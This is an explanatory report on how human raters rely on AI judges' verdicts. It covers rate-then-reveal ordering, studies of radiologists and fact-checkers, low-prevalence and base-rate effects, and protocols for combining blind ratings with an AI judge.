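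DeepMind raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the judge was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. If these rates held for a judge that is right 90% of the time, the raters' overall accuracy would be

0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 45% ≈ 82%.

Raters would under-respond to the judge, because they would be right 90% of the time if they always followed it. They would also over-rely on it, because without help they would have been right in 61.5% of the cases it gets wrong. The help would still be worth having, since unaided raters would be right only about 70% of the time overall.

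Even an ideal reasoner can over-rely under the DeepMind definition. Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time and the judge 80%, with independent errors and no other sign of who is right. The rater is most accurate when adopting every verdict, but is then wrong on all of the items the judge gets wrong, instead of 40% of them. Poor results on those items alone do not prove that a rater trusted the judge too much.

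A drop in accuracy over all items is better evidence of a mistake, because extra information never makes an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. The practised DeepMind raters were less accurate over all items when they saw the full display, so they must have given the judge too much weight, counted evidence twice or checked less carefully. The definitions therefore explain only part of the difference between the studies.

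The choice of items explains more of the difference. DeepMind's over-reliance figures come only from the uncertain sentences, on which the judge was less accurate than unaided raters. The fact-checkers judged statements at every level of confidence, and under-responded only when GPT-4o was confident. When it was unsure, they were more accurate than it was. The DeepMind raters also under-responded on sentences where their judge was highly confident, and the judge outperformed both assisted and unassisted raters on those sentences.

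The displays also differed. GPT-4o's 50% favored neither answer, and showing the fact-checkers mid-range probabilities barely affected their accuracy. The DeepMind judge gave a verdict on every sentence, even when its confidence was low, and most displays with a verdict also included an argument for it. A 55% confidence in "inaccurate" means a 45% chance that the sentence is accurate, but the word "inaccurate" may make the case look more settled than it is. The screen described such confidence as "low". But raters in the main comparison saw only sentences on which the judge's confidence was 75% or less, so they could not see how much more often it was right when its confidence was high.

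Feedback may also be part of the explanation. The fact-checkers had to answer questions about what calibration means, and they saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust GPT-4o. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that the assistant could be wrong, but the warning didn't tell them how often to expect errors. They describe immediate feedback only for a quiz before the task. Pay is a less likely explanation, because the bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance in DeepMind's study.

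No experiment has varied the items, the display and the feedback separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A project can still find out which problem its own raters have by comparing the accuracy of the judge alone, blind raters and raters who see the reference, using some items with ground truth at every level of the judge's confidence. If raters who see the reference are less accurate than the judge alone, they are following the reference too little or in the wrong cases. If they are less accurate than blind raters at some level of confidence, the project should hide the reference at that level.

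## Rating first and seeing the AI's verdict afterwards

A project can also have raters record a blind rating, then show them the AI judge's verdict and let them revise. Under this procedure, called rate-then-reveal, a rater who believes the Suez sentence is accurate saves that answer, learns that the AI judge rated the sentence inaccurate, and then keeps or changes the answer. Delphi panels follow the same order, with other people's answers as the reference. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes rate-then-reveal as a common way to measure reliance on AI advice.

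Answering first can protect a rater's judgment when the AI is wrong, because the rater has to examine the item before the AI's verdict can influence what they look at. But a rater who has just recorded "accurate" may feel committed to that answer and look for reasons to defend it instead of checking it again, which does harm when the AI correctly disagrees. Researchers testing the procedure therefore need to compare final answers under both orders, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

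### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test with radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI tool gave a probability for every finding and flagged in red those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. Eight others saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. The ground truth was the majority verdict of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labeled the images earlier.

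| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

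Radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But the experiment had 19 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI, and acknowledged that the experiment was too small to detect such small differences in accuracy.

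Accuracy is also a crude measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who left every answer on the default "no" would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group.

The clearest sign of the AI's influence comes from findings near the 60% threshold, where a tiny difference in probability decided whether the AI flagged them. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%. They had settled nearly all their answers before seeing any flags, so most of their increase must reflect real differences between the findings. The larger increase in the group that saw the AI at once suggests that the flags changed some diagnoses. This influence was mostly limited to minor findings. When flagged findings needed immediate care, radiologists accepted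 67% of them if they saw the AI at once and 65% if they saw it later.

### How often people revise

The eight radiologists who diagnosed first made 10,560 judgments and changed only 70 after seeing the AI's output. Of these changes, 65 moved towards the AI's judgment, resolving about 5% of the initial disagreements with it. If both groups would have agreed with the AI equally often without seeing its output, showing it from the start prevented roughly a fifth of the disagreements, so the output had much less effect when radiologists saw it after diagnosing.

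When these radiologists kept a first answer that the AI disagreed with, they were usually wrong. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on 90%, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

Stubbornness is only one possible reason. The radiologists saw the AI's output on all 33 findings at once, after they thought they had finished, and often spent little time on it. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that reopening a completed diagnosis takes too much effort. They suggest testing a version in which people review only the findings on which they disagree with the AI.

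Revisions were more common in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where each case required a single yes-or-no answer about prostate cancer. Eight radiologists judged 75 scans alone and then saw an AI system's prediction for each. On average, they disagreed with the AI on 22.6 scans and changed their answer on 4.6 (20%) of those. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. When they overruled the AI, they were right 44% of the time, so always accepting its answer would have given each of them only about two more correct answers out of 75.

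At least a month later, the same radiologists judged 100 scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, they were right 65.7% of the time when they diagnosed first and 64.7% of the time when they saw the prediction first. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because by the second round the radiologists had more practice and had each seen how accurate they and the AI were in the first. The median time per scan fell from 145 seconds to 116, perhaps partly because of practice. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt the veterinary experiment's apparent finding that answering first takes no extra time.

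People also hold on more firmly to answers they feel sure of. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when participants disagreed with an AI system, the more confident they had been in their own answer, the less often they switched to the AI's. This was true even after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right, although the analysis covered only 27 people and was not planned in advance. Holding on to a confident answer makes sense if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but it often wasn't among the fact-checkers who saw GPT-4o's probabilities.

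People may discount late AI advice simply because they have already seen what it is based on and learn little new from it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of user reviews often didn't change anyone's opinion when they appeared after the reviews, and that people agreed with them more when they came first. But the researchers who scored a flawed paper and then saw the corrected version revised their scores to about the same level as those of people who had never seen the flaw. So giving a first answer need not stop people from changing it if what they see next gives them a reason to.

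### Making people answer first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before they accept AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

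| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three ways to make people think first | 57% | 27% |

Making people think first recovered almost half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions, but it barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. The paper reports no significant difference between the three methods, so part of the apparent benefit of answering first may come from any interruption that gives people time to look at the picture.

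People can also abandon a correct first answer after seeing the AI's verdict. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI system's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 49 (66%) gave the right answer. After they saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, 32 (43%) were right. In the group that saw the assessment first, 34% were right at the same step, but the difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

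Only ten of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict. Another 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as wrong. When the AI contradicted them, people mostly hedged, and some might have kept their correct answer if the only options had been "guilty" and "innocent". But a larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. Among those who judged first, 31% ended up with the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's verdict first.

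The protection lasted in a newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers in China read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched the answer endorsed by a panel of seven experts, and the other half were misleading. For example, one description was of a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, because the silence supposedly showed a lack of engagement.

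| | Recommendation first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the recommendation was right | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Right when the recommendation was misleading | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Fully adopted a misleading recommendation | 46.8% | 25.8% |

When the AI's recommendations were misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as a separate group without AI. They were also less overconfident. In these cases, their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17 points, compared with 32 points for trainees who saw the recommendation first.

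The one-point loss on good recommendations suggests that commitment did little harm, but the experiment cannot rule out a loss of around ten points. The trainees also came from a single university, and Yan did not register the analysis in advance. Even so, the difference for misleading recommendations is large enough to take seriously, and it remained when the analysis included participants Yan had excluded for rushing or failing an attention check.

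### Doctors and the order of advice

Two studies of doctors reached opposite conclusions. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, report that doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. In one experiment, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee scans with a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Each used both orders, and for half of the scans in each order they also saw a heat map of the areas that had supposedly mattered most to the AI. Averaging the published figures over all 12 gives these accuracies:

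| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis only | 84% | 85% |
| AI's diagnosis and heat map | 85% | 78% |

The advantage of seeing the AI first comes entirely from the scans with heat maps. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, the order made almost no difference. Radiologists were right about 80% of the time without any help, and slightly less often when they diagnosed first and then saw a heat map. So the explanation, more than the order, seems to have caused the problem, much as the AI judge's reasoning did at Google DeepMind.

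The other experiment by Cabitza and colleagues shows a much larger gap. Forty-four heart doctors, some still in training, interpreted 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Among those who answered first, novices' accuracy rose from 45% to 63% after they saw the AI's diagnosis, and experts' only from 66% to 68%. In the group that saw the diagnosis first, novices were right 83% of the time and experts 82%.

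Reaching 83% is surprisingly good. Even novices who accepted every correct diagnosis from the AI would have had to be right in 43% of the cases it got wrong, which is nearly as often as the other novices were right without help. Different people worked under the two orders, so some of the gap may come from a difference in skill. Nobody can check this, because those who saw the AI first never gave an unaided answer.

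*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite order of results. Physicians were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis and least accurate when they had no AI. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, whereas commitment to that diagnosis would predict that they gained less.

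These physicians had to think aloud. Explaining a disagreement with advice takes more thought than leaving an answer unchanged on a form, so thinking aloud may have reduced the harm from committing to an answer first. A project could get a similar effect by asking raters for a short reason whenever they keep a rating that differs from the AI judge's. Fogliato and colleagues propose something like this for important findings, though for radiologists who see the AI's output first.

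### When answering first raises accuracy

The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. Let G be the number of percentage points by which answering first raises accuracy when the AI is wrong, and L the number by which it lowers accuracy when the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, answering first gives more correct final answers when

(1 − a) × G > a × L, or a < G / (G + L).

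Three of the experiments provide figures for both G and L:

| Experiment | G | L | Answering first is better if the AI is right less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, least disputed findings | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| *To Trust or to Think*, all three methods | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| Yan | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The veterinary AI was right on 94% of all findings, well above its threshold, which is consistent with radiologists being slightly more accurate when they saw its verdicts immediately. The simulated nutrition AI was right 75% of the time, close to its threshold, and the order hardly mattered. Yan's recommendations were right only half the time, far below their threshold of 94%, so answering first helped a great deal. These thresholds are rough. If the true loss on Yan's good recommendations were ten points instead of one, their threshold would fall to about 62%.

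A developer who applies this to a rating project needs to know how accurate the AI judge is on the items people will rate. In the Google DeepMind study, for example, the judge did worse than the majority vote of unaided raters on the sentences it was unsure about. Having raters answer before they see the verdict should help on such sentences, although none of the study's ten displays asked them to. On items where the judge is much better than the raters, answering first mostly preserves the raters' mistakes.

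### The value of the first answer

Rate-then-reveal records what each rater thought on their own, even when the final answers are no better. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, for example, the record includes the 49 correct answers that people gave before they saw the AI's mistake.

Like other blind ratings, first answers can also be averaged or used to measure the judge's errors. Cabitza and colleagues recommend having doctors diagnose before seeing the AI's answer when a hospital introduces an AI system and regularly afterwards, even though they found that seeing the AI first worked better. Otherwise nobody would notice if the doctors' unaided skill declined.

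A panel may benefit from rating first even if its members then revise their answers. In the prostate study, the majority vote of the eight radiologists was right on 51 of 75 scans before they saw the AI's predictions and on 55 afterwards, while the AI alone was right on 52. In the later round, with the AI visible from the start, the vote was right on 75 of 100 scans and the AI on 76. This would fit with answering first preserving some independence, but the panel's three-scan lead over the AI in the earlier round is weak evidence, and the two rounds differed in other ways.

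First answers are useful only if raters take them seriously, and some might enter anything just to get to the AI's verdict. This was not a problem in an experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues cite as evidence for answering first. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Those who answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate made better first predictions than people who never saw the algorithm, averaging 0.772 instead of 0.750 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their final predictions were the most accurate of any group, though only slightly better than those of people who saw the estimate from the start.

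This is probably because they had learned from the algorithm's estimates in earlier cases. That learning made them better at the task but, as with the medical trainees who had AI help in a workshop, it may also have made their first answers less independent. A project that needs strictly independent ratings therefore has to get some from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts on earlier outputs.

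Recording raters' first answers also lets a project act on disagreements that the raters would let pass. When the veterinary radiologists found something critical that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, and those who had diagnosed first in only 9%. These percentages are uncertain, since some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But even if the rater doesn't ask, a project that has both the blind rating and the AI judge's verdict can send every disagreement to another person, as Agudo and colleagues recommend, and hide both earlier answers from that person.

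## Telling raters how common faults are

The share of faulty outputs in a pool affects how often a rater's flags are right, just as it does for an AI judge's verdicts. It also affects how much evidence the rater should need before flagging an output as faulty.

### What the number changes

Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot outputs are harmful. A rater catches 90% of these, or 18, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, or 98. Only 18 of the 116 flags, about 16%, are right.

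Let the strength of the evidence be how many times more often such evidence turns up in harmful outputs than in harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a rater who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should flag an output when this strength exceeds

(harmless outputs / harmful outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If half the pool is harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 1, so the rater should flag anything that looks more harmful than harmless. If only 2% is harmful, the threshold rises to 49. If a miss is also 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops back to 1.

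The table shows how the rater in the example would do at the best threshold for a 2% base rate. It assumes that the strength of the evidence, on a logarithmic scale, follows one bell curve for harmful outputs and another of equal width for harmless ones.

| Cost of a miss | Harmful outputs caught (of 20) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 8 | 3 |
| 10 times a false alarm | 15 | 28 |
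| 49 times a false alarm | 18 | 98 |

The rater in the first row misses 12 of the 20 harmful outputs but makes the fewest mistakes overall. If a project tells raters that harm is rare but not how serious a miss is, they may therefore reasonably let most harmful outputs through.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

In an experiment Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching simulated baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect. Some of the misses may be slips, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly.

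Base rates also affect experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the radiologists' cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms in that session (27% instead of 20%), though this difference could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so the base rate was not the only thing that changed.

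*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. The result suggests that people mainly raise their threshold for reporting a target, which is the right response under the formula when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. It does harm when a miss is much worse, and people may not adjust enough for that. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, the more frequent targets were sometimes not the more rewarded ones, and frequency influenced the search more than reward did.

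An overall rate can also hide kinds of fault that are much rarer than the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Raters who know that 2% of outputs are harmful may look for insults and overlook the one output in ten thousand that explains how to make a poison.

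### Feedback and bursts of frequent targets

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each item whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, people mostly hear that "absent" was the right answer, which makes them even more reluctant to report a target.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies in 2007, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was a burst of trials with common targets and feedback, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This remedy also increased false alarms.

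*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such a burst with extra targets scattered through the task. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Both methods helped the students find more of the rare Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Planting obvious insults among chatbot outputs might therefore do little to help raters notice a dangerous drug dose. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers per case achieved.

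*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 users of a medical labeling app looked for cancerous white blood cells. Users got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers, and 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. The experiment changed only the feedback images. When 50% of them showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. The 50% share had made cancer seem more common than it was. Raising the share is useful if misses are worse than false alarms, but the result also means that raters pick up a base rate from the mix of practice items even if nobody states one.

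### When the category widens

People can also do the opposite and stretch a category as its examples become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

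Six further studies gave similar results. The shift occurred even when students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the experimenters told them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In the study closest to rating AI outputs, people judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

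Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that rarity can shift people's judgments in either direction, depending on whether they get feedback. They had 51 people judge dots both with and without feedback while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People called fewer borderline dots blue with feedback and more without it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying "blue" and make up for it, while people with feedback see that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, studied 803 users of a medical labeling app and also found that, with feedback, people missed targets more often when targets were rarer.

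Raters seem to widen a category less as faults become rarer when the answer is less a matter of opinion. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), experts and novices classified blood cells, and without feedback neither group's threshold moved much when cancerous cells became rarer. Raters who check dates are therefore probably less prone to widening than raters who decide whether a reply is "manipulative". If a developer makes a model less manipulative while raters widen the category, the measured rate will understate the improvement. The developer can check for this by showing raters the same outputs early and late, as Levari and colleagues did.

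### What people do with a stated rate

In classic experiments, people often ignore base rates. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that a description came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same probabilities that the person was an engineer. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in a thousand, if the test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. The right answer is about 2%, but the most common answer was 95%. An editor who treats 90% of the flags in the 1,000-output example as correct also ignores the base rate.

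In a forecasting tournament funded by the US government, some participants received less than an hour of training that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' accuracy scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters over four years. The training also covered other techniques, so this advice may account for only part of the improvement.

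*Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?* tested the effect of stating a rate more directly. In the experiment, 22 radiologists twice read the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. For each reading, the researchers either told them how many X-rays were abnormal, sometimes falsely, or gave no number.

| Group | Stated number of abnormal images | Images called abnormal | Normal images called abnormal |
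|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 19.5 | 5.4 |
| 3 | None | 20.4 | 6.1 |

(The third column follows from the reported errors.)

Radiologists called one or two more images abnormal when they were told to expect a higher number of abnormal images. With seven or eight radiologists in each group, these differences could be due to chance. However, the radiologists examined normal images for significantly longer when they expected more abnormal ones. In the first group, the time per normal image rose from about 8.5 seconds to 11.8.

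People's experience of how common something is can outweigh what they are told about it. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students had to remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. Some trained with about six explosive cylinders per mission and then faced about two. Although the researchers had correctly told them that there would be fewer explosive ones, they removed more harmless cylinders than students whose rate stayed similar.

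There is little direct evidence on people who rate AI outputs. The fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o could know the share of true claims, but the experiment had no group without such information, so it cannot show what difference this knowledge made.

### A panel should use the rate once

Telling raters how common faults are can make each rater more accurate but the panel less accurate, as sharing a score did in the 16-rater example. Suppose seven raters with independent errors judge the 1,000 outputs, and a majority decides. If each rater catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the majority catches practically all 20 harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 3 others. Now suppose the raters are told that only 2% of the outputs are harmful, and each adopts the threshold that minimizes their own mistakes. Each rater then makes about 14 mistakes instead of 100,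 but the majority catches only 6 of the 20 harmful outputs. It misses the rest because each rater now needs strong evidence to flag an output, and at least four raters must find that evidence in the same output.

Something similar may have happened in an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed. Students classified blood cells without feedback and were told before each block what share of the cells was cancerous. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes in groups of seven missed even more. The students also saw for themselves that few cells were cancerous, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of being told the share.

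The field experiment suggests that developers can reduce missed faults by combining ratings first and then applying the base rate to the result. Some users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Using images with known answers, the researchers first corrected each person's probabilities to match how often the cells were really cancerous. In the group whose feedback images were 20% cancerous, averages of nine corrected answers still missed about 55% of the cancerous cells. Correcting the average in the same way cut this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. This is probably because each corrected answer stays near the base rate unless that person's own evidence is strong, and averaging doesn't add up the evidence of nine people.

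### A filter changes the rate

Suppose an AI judge screens the 1,000 outputs and performs like the first rater, flagging 116 outputs, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The base rate of harm is then 16% among the flagged outputs and 0.2% (two of 884) among those it passed. A person who reviews the flagged outputs assuming the general rate of 2% will be far too skeptical of the flags, and one who spot-checks the passed outputs with the same assumption will expect about nine times as many harmful outputs as there are.

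*How one block of trials influences the next* gives a cancer rate of perhaps 0.5% in breast screening images, with 5% to 10% of cases suspicious enough for more tests. If screening missed no cancers, 5% to 10% of the patients called back would have cancer. Sending people an AI judge's uncertain verdicts also raises the error rate among the cases they see. At Google DeepMind, the judge was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on 40% of those where its verdict was uncertain.

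The fault rate for a filtered queue already takes the filter's flags into account, so a reviewer who starts from 16% should not count the phrase that triggered the flag as new evidence.

Raters who move between queues may also keep their old threshold. Twelve of the novices in the blood cell experiment first worked with feedback while only 20% of the cells were cancerous. They then saw 120 images without feedback, half of them cancerous, and were as reluctant to report cancer at the end as at the start.

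### When the rate becomes a quota

Raters told that about 10% of outputs are harmful may worry if they have flagged only one of the first 50, and start looking for four more. The radiologists who expected nine abnormal images did not go so far as to match that number, and called 16 abnormal. But they were experts looking for something definite, and a crowdworker who thinks the employer expects a certain number may feel more pressure to match it.

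Telling raters how common a fault is distorts the measurement even if the stated rate only partly influences them. Suppose the real rate is 2%, but raters are told it is 10% and report a figure halfway between that and what they would otherwise have found. The developer then measures 6%. If a new model halves the real rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.5%. Hiring more raters does not help, since they have all been told the same number.

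A developer can estimate the rate of harmful outputs without telling raters a rate, by using the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to AI judges. The developer uses test items to measure how often the raters catch harmful outputs and how often they flag harmless ones, then corrects the number of flags for these errors. In the first example, correcting the 116 flags gives the true rate of 2%.

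The test items must not make harm look common, though. Suppose the developer measured those two rates in a test where half the items were harmful, but in the real pool the raters catch only 70% of the harmful outputs and flag only 5% of the rest. They then raise 63 flags, from which the correction calculates a harmful share of minus 5%. To avoid this, the developer would have to scatter the test items thinly through the ordinary work. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, and took nine months to place a hundred test cases.

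## Rating protocols that use references and keep independent judgments

A project can collect blind ratings and still use an AI judge, as long as it decides in advance who sees what and when. The table lists four protocols for doing this.

| Protocol | What people do | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Combining afterwards | Rate every output blind, after which a formula adds the AI judge's verdict | Measurement, and small sets of training data |
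| Staged reveal | Rate blind, then see the evidence, then the verdict | Single decisions |
| Routing | Rate only the outputs the judge is unsure about | Large sets of training data |
| Blind share | Rate most outputs with help and a random share without it | Any long project that uses assisted ratings |

### Combining blind ratings with the judge's verdict

This protocol needs an AI judge, several raters per output and some test outputs with ground truth.

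1. The raters and the judge assess each output without seeing one another's answers.
2. The project uses the test outputs to estimate how often the raters and the judge are right, and how often they make the same mistakes.
3. A formula turns all the verdicts on an output into one probability that it is faulty.
4. The project stores the blind ratings alongside that probability.

Suppose half the sentences in a pool are inaccurate, three raters are each right 70% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Each rater's verdict then shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3, and the judge's by a factor of 4. If all three raters call a sentence inaccurate and the judge calls it accurate, the odds that it is inaccurate are (7/3)³ / 4, or about 3.2 to 1, so the raters are more likely to be right. If one rater instead agrees with the judge, the odds fall to (7/3)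 / 4, or about 0.6 to 1, and the judge is more likely to be right. Choosing the more likely verdict in every case is right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge alone and 78% for the raters' majority vote.

The protocol fails if the project misjudges how much the raters' errors overlap. If the three raters share so many mistakes that they are worth only 1.5 independent raters, their unanimous verdict shifts the odds by a factor of about 3.6, which is less than the judge's factor of 4. The project should then always follow the judge, but if it assumed the raters were independent, it would overrule the judge whenever all three disagreed with it.

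People also have to rate everything without help, which takes a lot of time. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters completed about 25 ratings an hour. The 1,918 sentences received an average of 5.5 ratings each, which would take about 420 hours at that pace.

The blind ratings may also be poor if the task is vague. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz argues that people are bad at expressing in a single number how well a long answer meets complex criteria. She prefers to have experts decide what information an answer should contain and let an AI system look for it in the outputs. For a question about the Suez Canal, an expert might write "closed for eight years", and the AI system could check thousands of answers for it. The expert writes the list before there are any verdicts, so no verdict can influence it, but a mistake in the list would affect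 the rating of every answer.

To evaluate the judge, the project compares its verdicts with the blind ratings alone, because the combined result already includes those verdicts. To label training data, the project can use the combined probability, so a sentence with odds of 3.2 to 1 is labeled 76% likely to be false.

### Revealing the reference in stages

For a single decision, the person responsible usually needs to see what the judge found. A staged reveal delays this:

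1. The rater reads the output and records a verdict, a confidence and a short reason.
2. The rater sees search results and quotes, and may revise the answer.
3. The rater sees the judge's verdict and confidence, and may revise again.
4. The project stores all three answers and the reason for each change.

Suppose a rater is 60% sure that the Suez sentence is accurate, then reads a quote saying that the canal reopened in 1975 and changes the answer. The record shows that the rater changed it because of evidence. If another rater ignores the quote and changes the answer only after seeing the judge's verdict, the people running the project know not to count the final answer as a second opinion.

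Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure to keep examiners from working backwards from a suspect to the evidence. In one case, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from a train bombing in Madrid belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened. A database search had suggested Mayfield, and the examiners compared his print with the one from Madrid side by side without first analyzing each alone. The colleagues who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later focused on a linear approach partly in response to this error.

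*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) calls its version linear sequential unmasking. An examiner analyzes the trace from the crime scene, documents the analysis and states how confident they are in it before seeing the suspect's sample. They may then change their analysis within limits, because the sample can alert them to something they overlooked. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. It could also let them revise uncertain judgments freely but require a blind review by another examiner when they change a confident one.

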